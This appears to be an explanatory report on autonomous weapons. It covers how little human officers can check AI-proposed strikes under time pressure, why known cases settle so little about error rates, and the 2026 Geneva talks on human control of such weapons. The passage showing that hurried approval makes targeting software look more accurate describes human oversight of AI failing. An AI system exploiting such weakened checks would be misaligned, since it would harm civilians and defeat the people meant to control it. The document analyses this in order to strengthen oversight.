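| Rule | Possible in 45 seconds | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | See that a picture of a rocket launcher in an open field matches its label | Establish whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter |
| Proportionality | Compare someone else's estimate of civilian harm with a set limit | Find out who is in the building and weigh their lives against what the attack would achieve |
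| Precaution | Check when the latest picture was taken | Seek more evidence, consider another weapon or time, or arrange a warning |

The officer can check only distinction from start to finish, and only in easy cases. For the other two rules, the officer relies on work that a colleague or the software has done. That may be acceptable if analysts have spent hours on the target and the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, but it is not if the analysts assumed that the officer would do the checking.

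A few difficult cases are enough to overwhelm the officer. If one proposal in ten needs ten minutes, the eight difficult ones in an hour's 80 take 80 minutes, and the other 72, at 45 seconds each, take 54. The total is 134 minutes of work, which requires three officers. One officer could handle about 36 proposals an hour with no breaks.

An officer who falls behind in reviewing proposed strikes can reject those there is no time to examine, let the queue grow, or approve faster. A commander who wants more strikes will usually notice the first two. Approving faster causes no visible trouble, especially if a rejection requires a written reason and an approval takes one click.

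The software may appear to improve as the checking gets worse. Suppose 8 of the 80 proposals are wrong and engineers count every approved proposal as correct. A careful officer catches six of the wrong proposals and approves the other 74 proposals, so the software scores 92.5 per cent. A hurried officer catches one and approves 79, and the score rises to almost 99 per cent. If the force then gives officers less time because the software seems to be doing well, they will catch even fewer mistakes.

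Former officials told Newsweek much the same about Iran. O'Connor reports their view that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, added that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The number of targets struck does not measure how many were correct.

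### Why the known cases settle so little

None of these accounts gives error rates for both machines and human crews working in similar conditions. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones are the closest to a sample of attacks. Even if each had attacked one lawful target, which is more than he claims, the true rate of wrongful attacks could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Zaporizhzhia provides one known failure, but the accounts give no count of the autonomous flights that ended differently.

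The public also hears about an unusual selection of cases. Investigators examined the Zaporizhzhia attack because civilians had died in a city and other drones had survived with readable memories. If a similar drone kills a soldier in a trench and destroys itself, nobody may ever learn how it chose him. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. The public record could therefore be missing both successful and disastrous autonomous attacks. Investigators may also wrongly count a drone on a programmed route as autonomous because it has no antenna.

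Almost everyone who has described these cases has an interest in how others see them. A developer wants customers, and Ukraine wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia. Central Command wants its campaign to look fast and lawful, while Israel faces accusations of unlawful attacks. Their statements may still be true, but a claim deserves more weight when it goes against its source's interest, as Fedorov's admission about Crimea did, or when a party with a different interest confirms it, as Nvidia did for the modules.

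### Records that would settle it

For each attack, investigators would need to know who or what selected the target, when the link last worked, what the operator saw and how many seconds passed between proposal and decision. They would also need the weapon's recording, an independent finding about who was hit, and the proposals that officers rejected, because without those rejections nobody can tell whether requiring approval ever changed anything.

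The same records should exist for human crews attacking similar targets in similar light, terrain and jamming. If 2 per cent of attacks by human crews and 1 per cent of attacks by machines were wrongful, researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Ukraine buys drones by the million, so reaching that number would be much easier than finding out afterwards who was killed in 4,600 places, many of them behind enemy lines.

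A force could learn a good deal without letting a machine attack anyone by running the target-selection software during ordinary piloted missions and recording which target it would have chosen while a crew made the real decision. Investigators would then judge both choices against the same evidence, without knowing which was the crew's. DevDroid's machine guns seem well suited to such a trial because they already detect and track people while an operator decides whether to fire. The results would not show how an enemy would behave once it knew that machines were choosing targets. Soldiers would soon try to deceive the machines, as the people of Zaporizhzhia are doing with plastic sheets.

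## What states have agreed on autonomous weapons and what they dispute

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, without reliable figures on how often armed machines attack the wrong target. By December 2026 they had agreed on a non-binding text and on two more years of work to develop it into an instrument, but not on whether that instrument would be legally binding.

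### Why one state can block a decision

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Supporters of binding rules want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one formal objection can block a proposal that the other 127 want. Even if each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, because states consult their allies and their objections are therefore not independent.

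The rule also keeps the main military powers in the talks, because they know nobody can outvote them. Japan, India and South Korea all cited the presence of those powers as a reason to continue under the convention. But under the rule, drafters have to remove whatever a determined state refuses to accept.

The parties set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the parts of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. The group had only ten days of formal meetings a year.

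UNODA lists a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September, one day before the deadline. On the final afternoon, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without formally missing a deadline. The group's report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

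### What the September text contains

The report's description of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what a system can do, is a working one that states may change later.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair and governments describing the rest of the report. By their account, the report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and sets out related prohibitions. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use complies with the law. It also calls for measures to reduce risks, including bias, and to ensure that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. It says that people remain accountable for decisions about these weapons and cannot transfer that accountability to a machine.

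The prohibitions add little to existing law. Human Rights Watch says the text restricts systems that cannot comply with that law, and the ICRC told the meeting that the report mostly recalls general principles and rules. Governments disagreed about whether the text they had adopted kept the intended structure, which bans some weapons and regulates the rest. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba complained that it did not.

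The requirement for human involvement is easier to understand from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" let the degree of involvement vary with the situation. But the draft also listed measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
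- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

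None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Under the December draft, a commander could have let the armed patrol aircraft autonomously attack a certain class of warship in one part of the strait for half an hour, provided that someone could call it off and had assessed the legal position.

The adopted report is less specific. Norway said it lists only some of the measures needed to maintain human control, and the ICRC said it lacks the operational guidance that developers and users need. Italy's delegate described human judgment and control as exercised "directly or indirectly". Instructions a commander gave hours earlier might count as indirect control, and nothing in these accounts indicates that the report limits how old such instructions can be.

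### What the last round removed

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. It says the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the text now covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law.

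Most of this agrees with the earlier drafts and with what governments said afterwards, but those sources also reveal losses that Human Rights Watch does not list:

| Provision | In earlier drafts | In the adopted report, as states and the ICRC describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | December and July | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | June and July, but not December | Absent |
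| Due regard for ethical considerations | December | Absent |
| Human authorisation before important changes to the mission | December and July | Absent |
| New legal review after important modifications | December | Absent |
| Limits on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems | December | Absent |
| Law with which use must comply | "International law", in particular the law of armed conflict | "International law applicable in armed conflict" |

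The last row suggests that Human Rights Watch slightly overstates how much the scope narrowed. The chair and Brazil used the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include some human rights law as well as the law of armed conflict. The change still matters because a text limited to armed conflict would not cover police using the same weapons in peacetime.

Brazil also wrongly said that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability. The December draft contains none of those words, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some observers complained about the omission in January. The provisions returned by June and disappeared again in September, so they never had secure support.

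Negotiators seem to have dropped the rule on changes to the mission in the last few hours. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey was still explaining its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters authorised by a person on the final afternoon. The following week, Norway listed that requirement among the omissions. If an instrument also omitted it, software on the patrol aircraft could widen its own search area without breaking any specific rule, though the general duty to comply with the law would still apply.

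The most serious loss is probably the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called it essential because it applied the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to autonomous weapons. Removing it doesn't make indiscriminate attacks lawful, but a commander who wanted to use a poorly understood weapon would have to work out from general rules, without a specific clause, whether that was allowed.

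### Disputes over words

Some of the arguments were mainly about wording, such as whether to keep the word "lethal". The word is in the expert group's name and might suggest that the description covers only weapons meant to kill. According to Acheson, the chair had already deleted a separate definition of "lethal" before the December draft. That draft said that a system still counts if its users employ it only to damage objects or injure people, so keeping or dropping the word would change little. For example, an aircraft that only disabled boats' engines would still fall within the description if it could identify, select and engage them.

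Whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" mattered more. Acheson reports concerns that the extra word would narrow the description, because a weapon would have to perform all three functions to be covered. A manufacturer could then have a person identify suspect boats, let the aircraft choose which of them to attack, and claim the description did not apply. The chair added a clause to prevent this narrowing, though some observers thought it inadequate. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says states began to agree on including the word in March, when the dispute moved to how the text should express it.

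The dispute over the words "control" and "judgment" is partly about substance. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak. Human Rights Watch, in its September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted phrase, "control and human judgment", applies it only to judgment.

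A person can have judgment or control without the other. An officer who studies the strait and then launches an aircraft that nobody can recall has used judgment but given up control. An operator who can stop the aircraft but cannot see what it is attacking has some control but very little basis for judgment. Read strictly, the adopted phrase might also allow control by another machine, such as software that calls the aircraft back at the edge of its area. France would presumably reject that reading, since it said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control.

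The chair removed an entire paragraph because of a dispute over "shall" and "should", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing duties look optional. Austria regretted the removal, saying the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues.

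### Disputes over what a machine may do

Better drafting would not settle the main disagreements. One concerns the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire them. None of the drafts from December onwards included the ban.

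A second disagreement concerns objects that are only sometimes military. A warship is a military objective by its nature, whereas a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, because a bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. In the strait, this rule would allow an aircraft to attack an enemy warship by itself but not a fishing boat laying mines. An enemy could exploit the rule by using fishing boats, so a force would need an operator ready to decide whether to attack them. Earlier drafts included a similar restriction, but the July draft left it out.

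States also disagree about how closely people must supervise these weapons. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. Russia called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. Austria objects that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. If Russia's view prevailed, two navies could both claim to keep control of their patrol aircraft, one by approving each shot and the other by drawing a boundary on a map.

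In another United Nations transcript, one delegation opposed wording in the description that referred to the moment of engagement. It argued that who determines the target matters, not when the weapon carries out that decision. This makes sense for a missile aimed at a particular warship, but it is less convincing if hours pass between the decision and the attack, because the ship may have surrendered in the meantime.

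### What governments wanted next

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harmful effects of war and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States praised the new description and the paragraphs on control and human judgment. It asked for several more years of work to clarify how existing law applies, with more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel said it was ready to continue under a future mandate and stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any recommendations.

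Supporters of a treaty were impatient to negotiate. Ireland said that another round of conceptual discussion would run counter to current needs, and Austria said it would settle none of the outstanding issues. Brazil had called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had made a similar call on behalf of the African parties.

The reported levels of support vary because they count different things:

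| States | What they supported | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots, August |
| 76, of which 70 are parties to the convention | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch, September |
| 163 | A General Assembly committee resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument | ICRC, after the October vote |
| About 100 | Legally binding rules within a short time | Reuters, November |

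The largest number shows that few states oppose negotiations altogether, but it doesn't measure how many want a treaty. States use the word "instrument" when they want to leave open whether the result will be legally binding, so a government could vote for the resolution and still prefer guidelines.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Because of the procedural disputes, the conference did not carry out its formal review of how states are applying the convention and its existing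 protocols.

The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, the group is to continue developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a protocol.

This goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. It resembles the American request for a multi-year process more than the quick, binding negotiations that about 100 states wanted. The parties also postponed the hardest decision, whether to adopt a binding protocol, and kept the consensus rule, so a single state could still block a protocol in 2028.

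Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay puts "civilians and humanity at risk". Her coalition also objected that states had excluded outside organisations from many of the discussions. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

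Nakamitsu is right that states can still choose a treaty, but armed forces can field more of these weapons while states decide, as van Rooijen points out. How much harm the delay does depends on whether the treaty's opponents would have signed one in 2026. If not, an immediate mandate to negotiate might have led to deadlock or to a treaty they didn't join.

### Negotiating by another route

The October vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Resolutions approved there go to the full Assembly, usually in December. The Assembly can decide by majority, so no single state could stop it from starting negotiations, but any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

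The convention offers a second route. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 a state can propose a protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agrees, the secretary-general must call a negotiating conference open to every state.

A majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, can call a conference to adopt a protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September would be enough if at least 65 of them supported this procedure, but some may want negotiations only if the main military powers take part. Under Article 8, the conference must adopt protocols the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so opponents who attended could try to block the protocol.

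States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. Singapore warned in September that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. South Africa and South Korea feared that separate forums would divide the effort. Stop Killer Robots replies that states which value international law should go ahead even if others refuse, and that the choice of forum matters less than starting.
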